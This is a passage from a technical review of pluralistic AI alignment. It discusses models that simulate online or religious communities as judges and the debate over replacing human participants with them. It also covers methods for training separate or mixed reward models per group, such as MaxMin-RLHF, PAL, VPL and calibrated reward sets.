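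Liu and colleagues tested seven models on 44 questions from the World Values Survey, for China, Germany, Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom. Training on just 509 conversations raised the share of individual answers that Llama 3.1 8B predicted correctly from 32 to 40 percent. It also brought the distribution of answers closer to the real one for six of the seven models, though in some cases only slightly, and made it slightly worse for Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen without CLCA still matched the survey better than any of the other models did with it, so switching to Qwen improved the match more than CLCA did.

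In control experiments, training Llama on conversations about mathematics produced at most about a fifth of the improvement in distribution match, and training it on conversations about facts such as national dishes and holidays produced none. Something about ordinary social interaction therefore seems to matter. Cao and colleagues swapped the countries, but none of these controls did, so it is unclear how much the models learned about China in particular and how much about answering such questions in general.

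The invented conversations can also contain stereotypes. In one, a Chinese security guard offers to escort a tourist to the restroom. The offer is labeled as a courtesy due to an older person in Chinese culture, because the tourist is 45 and the guard is 35, but most security guards anywhere might do the same. When Liu and colleagues showed a small sample of these cultural explanations to people from each country, Japanese reviewers accepted 92 percent and Germans only 61 percent. No member of a target group wrote any of the training text, so this method depends even more on how the stronger model represents a culture than *Community-Cross-Instruct* does.

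### Sounding like members and reacting like them

Recent work has made community models easier to build but mostly tests how they write. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) collected 16 million comments from 112 Reddit forums and compared five ways of dividing users into communities, such as by forum, the language they use or who replies to whom. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real comments better. Perplexity was 58 for the original model, 45 after training on all the comments together, and 38 after training with each comment labeled by its forum. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from learning how Reddit users write in general.

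Dividing users by forum also made the communities easiest to tell apart. A classifier identifying the community from the generated text scored 0.26, compared with about 0.10 for guessing. But of the five groupings, this one produced the text that least resembled real comments. A model can apparently become more recognizable as a member of a group by exaggerating the group's habits, which would be a fault in a judge.

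Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, asked two Gemini models, without fine-tuning them, to react to news about Covid-19 as members of 207 Reddit forums would. Telling the models which forum they represented made them much better at estimating how positive or negative each forum usually was, but it hardly helped them predict reactions to particular articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the attitude correctly 63 percent of the time when it wasn't told the forum and 62 percent when it was. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 59 to 63 percent. Since a judge rates particular texts, matching a community's general style is not enough, and a community model should be tested on particular texts.

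A developer could easily train a judge on sermons or a denomination's magazines, but none of these projects did this and then asked worshippers to check the verdicts. The training might not work, since Liu and colleagues cite a study by Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) in which fine-tuning on text such as news or the Bible did not reliably move a model toward a chosen culture's values.

### Who speaks for a community

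Training on a community's posts gives more weight to members who post more. If one person writes 200 posts and 50 others write one each, that person supplies 80 percent of the training data. A developer can limit the number of posts per author, but members who never post will still be missing from the data.

How researchers identify members can narrow the sample further. Jiang and colleagues counted active Twitter users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican ones. They excluded anyone who followed politicians from both parties. Fewer than a quarter of the million users in their sample qualified for either party. Both models gave a high rating to Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the kind of people who use Twitter.

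News and broadcasts have a similar bias toward attentive people. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (2023), Chu, Andreas and colleagues trained models on online news, television or radio, then compared the models' predictions with survey answers about Covid-19 and consumer confidence. The predictions were better for people who followed the media closely. A model trained on sermons may likewise represent clergy best, followed by regular churchgoers, then people who attend only at Christmas.

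Even a complete archive of a community's writing would leave out much of what members take for granted, because they often discuss what they disagree about. A Catholic forum may contain thousands of posts about the Latin Mass and hardly any arguing that one should visit a sick parent. A judge trained on this forum could learn a lot about liturgy and still fall back on its original values when it rates advice about a sick parent. Asking members to write down the principles they think too obvious to mention would fill some of these gaps.

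### Replacing members' voices

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants in research or AI development with language models. The proposals promised faster and cheaper work, more diverse data, and less human exposure to harmful tasks. Agnew and colleagues raise practical objections, such as that the views a model expresses stay fixed after training while people's views change, but they accept that better technology may solve these problems.

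Their deeper objection would apply even to an accurate model. They argue that genuine participation gives people some power over the result. A participant can refuse to take part, object to a badly framed question or report unethical work to a journalist. A model trained on that person's posts can't do these things for them, so their power passes to the developer. Simulating a marginalized group to include it may therefore exclude it again.

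Agnew and colleagues also argue that researchers can interpret a person's rating only because they can imagine being in that person's place. If an alien bumped the mouse and entered a 2 on a preference scale, nobody could tell what the 2 meant. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) similarly treats models as tools for simulating language, not as participants. This objection seems less serious for judges than for psychology, because a judge can be useful if its verdicts match those of community members, whether or not it has preferences. But checking that they match still requires asking members for their verdicts.

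The case for community models is strongest when members can't provide enough judgments themselves. A reward model may need tens of thousands of comparisons, far more than a small congregation could label. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) similarly recommends CommunityLM as a scalable way to map partisan worldviews across places. If the only alternative is an ordinary judge that no member has influenced, a community model may bring the verdicts closer to members' views. Jiang and colleagues argue that simpler automated methods misread a community more often, but they also say their model is no substitute for engaging with its members.

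It is sometimes hard to tell whether a community's members can't be asked or don't want to be. When He and colleagues posted their survey questions in the forums they had modeled, moderators removed the posts and some forums banned their accounts. They took this as evidence that online communities are difficult to survey directly, which supports the case for a model. But the removals and bans also look like an exercise of the power to refuse that Agnew and colleagues want to protect, and a model trained on the forums' old comments bypasses that power.

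Agnew and colleagues suggest asking communities whether they want to give up their role. A developer could ask a forum's moderators or a church's council before training a judge, then have members review a few hundred of the judge's verdicts. The review would give members real influence only if the developer agreed in advance to correct or withdraw the judge when they objected.

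## Training a separate reward model for each group

A reward model usually converts a group's preferences into scores that are used to train another model, whether those preferences come from the group's members or from a judge that represents them. A single reward model trained on several groups can lose the differences between them, even when every label is correct. Training a separate reward model for each group keeps those differences but leaves each model with fewer examples to learn from.

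Some of these studies went on to train another model, which studies of the earlier techniques rarely did. Most tested only how well the scores predicted held-out preferences, many of which came from simulated people.

### What pooling hides

Suppose 70 percent of raters belong to a group that chooses reply A over reply B with probability 0.9. The other 30 percent belong to a group that chooses B with probability 0.9. The share of all choices that favor A is

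0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The table converts each probability into a Bradley–Terry reward gap, meaning A's score minus B's.

| Raters | Probability of choosing A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 0.90 | +2.20 |
| Smaller group | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Everyone pooled | 0.66 | +0.66 |

The pooled gap is too small for the larger group and has the wrong sign for the smaller one. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that an ordinary reward model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap. It therefore can't distinguish this divided population from one in which everyone mildly prefers A.

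Training another model on the pooled scores removes most of what remains of the smaller group's view. If the penalty for departing from the original model has a weight of 0.1, and the original model was equally likely to give reply A or reply B, a score gap of 0.66 makes A about 760 times as likely as B.

Collecting more data doesn't eliminate the error from fitting one reward model to every group's ratings. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for reward models that score a reply by a weighted sum of its features. Even with unlimited data, the weights fitted to the pooled ratings differ from a group's own weights by at least a certain amount. This minimum grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters shrinks.

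With more than two replies, though, pooling doesn't always favor the larger group's first choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a pooled reward model with enough data ranks replies by how often each one beats a randomly chosen rival, a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three replies in the order A, C, B and 40 percent rank them C, B, A. C beats a random rival 70 percent of the time and A only 60 percent, so the model ranks C, the compromise, first even though most raters prefer A.

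Many developers keep only the majority's choice in each pair. When they do, A wins both of its comparisons and comes first. A developer who has to pool votes from several groups should therefore keep the individual votes.

### One reward model for each known group

The simplest alternative is to fit a reward model r_g for each group g, using only the choices of that group's members. The loss for one choice is

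−log σ( r_g(chosen) − r_g(rejected) )

where σ is the Bradley–Terry formula. The data has to record which group each rater belongs to, and each group has to supply enough choices to train a model.

Suppose ten equal groups make a total of 1,000 choices between A and B, and the pool is about evenly divided. The estimated reward gap between A and B, in log-odds, has a standard error of about 0.06 for the pool and 0.20 for one group's 100 choices. The group's own estimate is more accurate only if its true gap differs from the pool's by more than about 0.19, a preference of roughly 55–45. Real reward models apply what they learn from one text to others, so the threshold will differ, but a pooled model can still represent small groups with ordinary preferences more accurately than separate models would.

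Groups also overlap. A conservative Catholic woman belongs to at least three, and a separate model for every combination of ten groups could mean 1,024 models. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoid this by learning a single rule that accounts for all of a user's memberships when choosing responses. The number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population. If the smallest group makes up 1 percent of users, the rule needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as it would if that group made up 10 percent.

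Brodkey and his colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. For the group that fared worst, the best fixed mix of coffees would have been 8 percent more satisfying than what the method chose, compared with 28 percent for a pooled method. The method chooses responses directly instead of training a reward model. Choosing among four coffees is also far simpler than writing replies.

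### Naming the community in a shared model

A shared reward model can learn what communities have in common from all their data and use each community's own votes only for the differences. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *ComPO*, did this by putting the name of a Reddit forum in front of each question. The loss is

−log σ( f(g, x, chosen) − f(g, x, rejected) )

where g is the forum's name, x is the question and f is the score. The data has to include the community's name with every comparison, but not the identity of any voter.

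The training set contained about 1.37 million pairs of comments from 187 forums. In each pair, the preferred comment appeared later than the other but had at least twice as many upvotes, which removes the advantage of early comments. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs that the reward model, based on Llama 2 7B, ranked correctly.

| Forums about | Without the name | With the name |
|---|---|---|
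| Science | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| Finance | 65.7 | 66.0 |
| Politics | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| History | 64.1 | 65.2 |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3 | 64.5 |

The forum's name never added more than 1.2 points. Kumar and colleagues suspect it is redundant in some forums, perhaps because the question already reveals which forum it came from. *VASTU* found a similarly small benefit from training its best encoder separately for each Reddit community.

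Average accuracy may understate the benefit of separate models, because forums probably agree about most pairs. If they disagreed about only 5 percent of pairs and a pooled model got half of those wrong, correcting all of those errors would raise accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. A developer should therefore test the model on pairs that communities rank differently.

The effect on trained models was clearer. Kumar and colleagues used DPO to train chatbots on the votes, without the reward models. Human raters preferred the replies, and automated measures scored them higher, when training and prompts included the forum's name. A random forum's name made the replies worse. The chatbots must have learned something specific to each forum, although this doesn't show that a reward model would teach a chatbot the same thing.

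### Finding groups by clustering

A developer may know who made each choice without knowing which groups people belong to. Chakraborty and colleagues find the groups by starting with several reward models and alternating two steps. In the first step, they assign each person to the reward model u that maximizes

Π σ( r_u(chosen) − r_u(rejected) )

with one factor for each of the person's choices. In the second, they retrain each reward model on the people assigned to it.

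If one model gives a person's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the product is 0.34. If another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the product is 0.14, so the person joins the first model's cluster. The method needs several choices from each person, and the developer has to choose the number of clusters.

In a test with 60 simulated raters from two groups, every rater was in the right cluster after four rounds. This was an easy test, because GPT-4 made all the choices according to a prompt that described each group's preferences, and real groups are much less uniform.

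Clusters also aren't labeled by group. Sorensen and colleagues found that people who rate toxicity alike often belong to different demographic groups. A developer who wants a judge to represent Catholics would still need choices made by known Catholics to check whether any cluster matches them.

### Treating people as mixtures

Clustering puts each person wholly in one group. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, treat people as blends of a few typical sets of preferences. (They are a different team from the one behind SPICA.) Person i has an ideal point

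a_i = w_i1 p_1 + … + w_iK p_K

where the K prototypes p are the same for everyone and the person's weights w are at least zero and add up to 1. The probability that the person prefers reply L to reply R increases with

‖f(R) − f(a_i)‖² − ‖f(L) − f(a_i)‖²

where f is a learned function that places replies and ideal points in the same space. People therefore tend to prefer the reply closer to their ideal point.

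For example, suppose the space is a line with prototypes at 0 and 10. A person with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 has an ideal point at 7. They should prefer a reply at 6 to a reply at 2, because the squared distances from their ideal point are 1 and 25.

The data has to identify each rater and include enough of their choices. Adding a new rater only requires estimating their weights, because the prototypes stay fixed. But more prototypes mean more weights to estimate, and Chen and colleagues found in simulations that modelling differences between raters with too few choices from each can give worse results than a single shared model.

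PAL's results depended heavily on how much people disagreed. One test added color filters to pictures so that two groups of users had opposite preferences. PAL predicted 95.2 percent of choices correctly, compared with 75.4 percent for a pooled model. But on people's real preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, PAL scored 59.66 percent with five prototypes and 59.28 percent with one.

Chen and colleagues blame the second result on the data. The raters had followed a strict rubric, and the dataset's developers had kept only those who agreed sufficiently with the researchers. This explanation is plausible, but it also means the test provides little evidence that PAL can capture real differences in values.

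### Inferring hidden preferences

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes variational preference learning (VPL), which works without prototypes. An encoder takes several comparisons by one person and estimates a list of numbers, z, that represents the unrecorded facts behind the choices. The reward model then uses z to score replies, so the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula becomes r(A, z) − r(B, z).

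Because the encoder can't be certain about z, it produces a probability distribution q over possible values. The training loss is the average over that distribution of

−log P(choice | z)

plus KL(q ‖ p), which measures how far q is from a standard distribution p that is the same for everyone. Training therefore moves a person's distribution away from the standard one only if doing so improves the predictions enough.

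VPL needs the same data as an ordinary reward model, plus several comparisons known to come from the same person. It doesn't need anyone's age, religion or politics. It also measures its own uncertainty, so a developer can choose each person's next question by how much the answer would reveal. Poddar and colleagues report gains of 10 to 25 percent over earlier methods in language tasks where users' preferences conflicted.

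However, the penalty can make VPL ignore z, which turns it back into a single pooled reward model. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this happens when the data is sparse or the reward model is flexible enough to fit the choices without z. For each person, they invent a counterpart who makes the opposite choice every time, and they use the reversed preferences to guide the encoder. This reduced the problem and improved predictions in their experiments.

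A developer can check for the problem by giving the reward model another person's z. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model isn't using z.

PAL and VPL both describe individuals, so a developer who wants a group's verdict has to average their predictions for many members.

### One trained model for several groups

A developer who wants a reward model to represent one group's values can train it on that group's scores alone, and can train a separate model for each additional group. Deciding what to do is harder when one model has to serve everyone.

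MaxMin-RLHF concentrates on the worst-off group. It looks for the model π that maximizes

min over groups u of E[r_u(reply)] − β × KL(π ‖ original model)

At each step, MaxMin training finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the model to raise that group's reward. Suppose reply A scores 3 for the larger group and −1 for the smaller one, while reply C scores 1 for both. With a 70–30 split, A has the higher average (1.8 versus 1.0), but MaxMin favors C because its lowest score is 1, compared with −1 for A.

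The method compares scores between groups, but preferences alone don't justify this because they show only the gaps between a group's own scores. Adding 3 to every score for the smaller group wouldn't change its predicted choices, but it would raise A's lowest score to 2 while C's stayed at 1, so MaxMin would switch to A. A developer needs a common starting point, such as each group's average score for the original model's replies. The developer may also need to adjust the size of the gaps, since Poddar and colleagues found that reward scales can vary widely between people.

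Chakraborty and colleagues tested both the scores and the models trained on them. GPT-4 supplied the preferences of two simulated groups, and the researchers trained pooled reward models with different numbers of raters from each. The table shows reward accuracy for one pair of groups and win rates averaged over three pairs, all as percentages. A win means that GPT-4, judging by that group's preferences, preferred the trained model's reply to the original model's.

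| Group 1 to group 2 | Reward accuracy, group 1 | Reward accuracy, group 2 | Win rate, group 1 | Win rate, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 55.2 | 52.9 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 56.3 | 48.2 |
| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 55.0 | 45.4 |

Most of the damage to the reward model had already occurred at a ratio of 2:1, where accuracy for the smaller group fell slightly below guessing. The trained models followed the same pattern. At every ratio except 1:1, the smaller group would on average have been better off with the original model.

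MaxMin won 56.6 percent of comparisons for the first group and 57.2 percent for the second. The fair comparison is with the pooled model at 1:1, because Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained MaxMin on equal numbers of raters from the two groups. MaxMin's advantage over the 1:1 model was 1.4 points for the first group and 4.3 for the second, smaller than its advantage over the 10:1 model. With only 50 test prompts, differences of 1.4 and 4.3 points could be due to chance.

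GPT-4 also simulated the raters and graded the results. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn the preferences GPT-4 attributes to two groups, which may differ from those of real members.

In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80 percent of simulated raters preferred positive movie reviews and 20 percent preferred short ones. The model trained on a pooled reward wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while the MaxMin model wrote reviews that were both positive and short. These two preferences are compatible, whereas no single reply can satisfy both groups if one wants a chatbot to recommend visiting a medium and the other wants it to discourage the visit.

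### A set of reward models without group labels

Another approach is to represent the division of opinion without saying who holds which view. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward models and give each one a weight. The set's prediction for A over B is the total weight of the models that score A higher:

p̂(A beats B) = Σ α_j × 1[r_j(A) > r_j(B)]

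The bracket equals 1 when model j scores A higher and 0 otherwise. The set of models is calibrated if p̂ is close to the share of people who prefer A, as measured by the squared error averaged over many pairs. For example, if 66 percent of people prefer A, models with a total weight of 0.66 should favor it. The data has to include several people's votes on the same pair, but it doesn't have to identify the voters.

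Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed for an average squared error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, however many raters there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they add one model at a time. They train the first model on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining errors, adjusting all the weights after each addition. If the current set gives A too much support on some pairs, the next model learns to favor B there.

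They tested sets of up to eight models, built from Llama 3 8B, on four datasets. Two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single model that always picks the majority's favorite, and the gains tapered off at about six. But the single model in that comparison can't represent a 66–34 split. An ordinary reward model can do so through the size of its reward gap, although training another model on its scores would still push that model toward A.

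The votes were also noisy. Two of the datasets averaged about four votes per pair. With four voters, the typical sampling error for a 66–34 split is 24 percentage points. Another dataset used model scores instead of human votes.

Halpern and colleagues had each reward model rank 100 replies to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed between models, most clearly on the three larger datasets. They didn't train a chatbot on any of the scores, so the result shows only that the reward models differ.

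The missing labels are a serious limitation for a judge with an assigned value system. Suppose people divide evenly on abortion rights and gun control. The totals could come from the usual two groups, one supporting both and the other opposing both, or from two groups that each support only the one the other opposes. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the actual grouping can't be determined from vote shares, and they aim only for some set of reward models that matches the shares. One of the models may happen to resemble a religious group's values, but a developer would need that group's own choices to identify it.

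Removing extreme models could also remove a minority's model. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can drop models that disagree too often with the population without losing much calibration, provided the cutoff is lenient enough. But if two groups make up 70 and 30 percent of the population and disagree about every pair, the smaller group's model disagrees with a randomly chosen person 70 percent of the time, more than twice the larger group's 30 percent. The strictest cutoff their theorem considers would exclude that model as an outlier.

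### Collecting preferences that reveal group differences

All these methods depend on data in which groups express different preferences, and such data is hard to collect. The *PRISM* dataset (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) links ratings of live chatbot conversations to profiles of the 1,500 participants. They came from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country, and had about five conversations each. The data is useful for studying individual differences, but most countries have far too little of it to train a reward model. Participants also chose what to talk about, so two groups' ratings can differ because they discussed different subjects.

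The replies that raters choose between can limit the data even when there are enough raters. If a devout user has to choose between two secular answers to a question about grief, the choice may show a preference for brevity but nothing about religion. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the output of 21 language models. According to *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, the models showed much less variation than the people, which limits what existing preference data can capture. Zhang and Milli's team therefore generated deliberately varied replies for their own dataset, *Community Alignment*. A developer collecting preferences from a religious group should also vary the replies and include some that reflect the group's values.

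Ali and colleagues tested how feedback design affects a trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses about gender. Men rated the responses as 18 percent less toxic than women did, conservatives rated them as about 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale.

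The team then used DPO, without separate reward models, to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on each group's ratings. On average, training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and the difference between training on White and Black raters' ratings was 0.046.

How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect than whose ratings they used. The table shows how much training lowered toxicity compared with the untrained models.

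| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.242 |
| Average for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rating per response | 0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Unanimous ratings probably did worst because raters disagreed in about 85 percent of cases, which left little data. But the amount of data doesn't explain everything, because averaging worked much better than taking one person's rating, even though both leave a single label per response. Five-point ratings also lowered toxicity more than two-point ratings did, by 0.242 compared with 0.198.

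GPT-4o-mini scored every group's outputs by the same standard, so these results don't show that any group got a model closer to its own values. A lower toxicity score means only that GPT-4o-mini rated the text less toxic. A model trained on conservatives' ratings may have scored lower on emotional awareness and still suited conservatives better, but testing that would require asking them.

### Groups that disagree among themselves

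Halpern and colleagues object to group reward models in general. They argue that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that the same person may have different preferences in different contexts. Narrower groups would be more uniform but might have too little data to train on.

Ali and colleagues' ratings support the first point. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, to measure how much raters within each group agreed about toxicity. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. A reward model for conservatives would therefore pool many conflicting opinions, just as a reward model for everyone does.

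One reply is to stop using groups. PAL and VPL model individuals, and the calibrated set models disagreement without identifying who disagrees. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set to full personalization, partly because a model fitted to each user could reinforce existing biases and create echo chambers. But these alternatives don't help much when the assignment names a group. If a Catholic school wants a judge that reflects Catholic parents' preferences, the school still has to know what Catholic parents prefer.

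Another reply, from Brodkey and colleagues, is that group data can help even when a group's members differ. Their method guarantees each group a result close to a benchmark set by its own best fixed mix of responses, and the guarantee gets stronger as members agree more. When almost all members share a favorite response, the group can get nearly all the satisfaction that response would give. When they don't, the group still gets some protection against being ignored.

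The objection seems strongest against broad demographic groups, which developers often use because the data is available and not because members share a standard. It is weaker against a congregation or a moderated forum, where people join partly because of shared norms. A developer can test either kind of group by training one reward model on the group's choices and others on equally many choices by random sets of raters, then comparing how well each predicts the choices of group members left out of training. If the models trained on random sets do just as well, the group's data has shown no distinctive preferences, and a pooled model with more examples is probably better.
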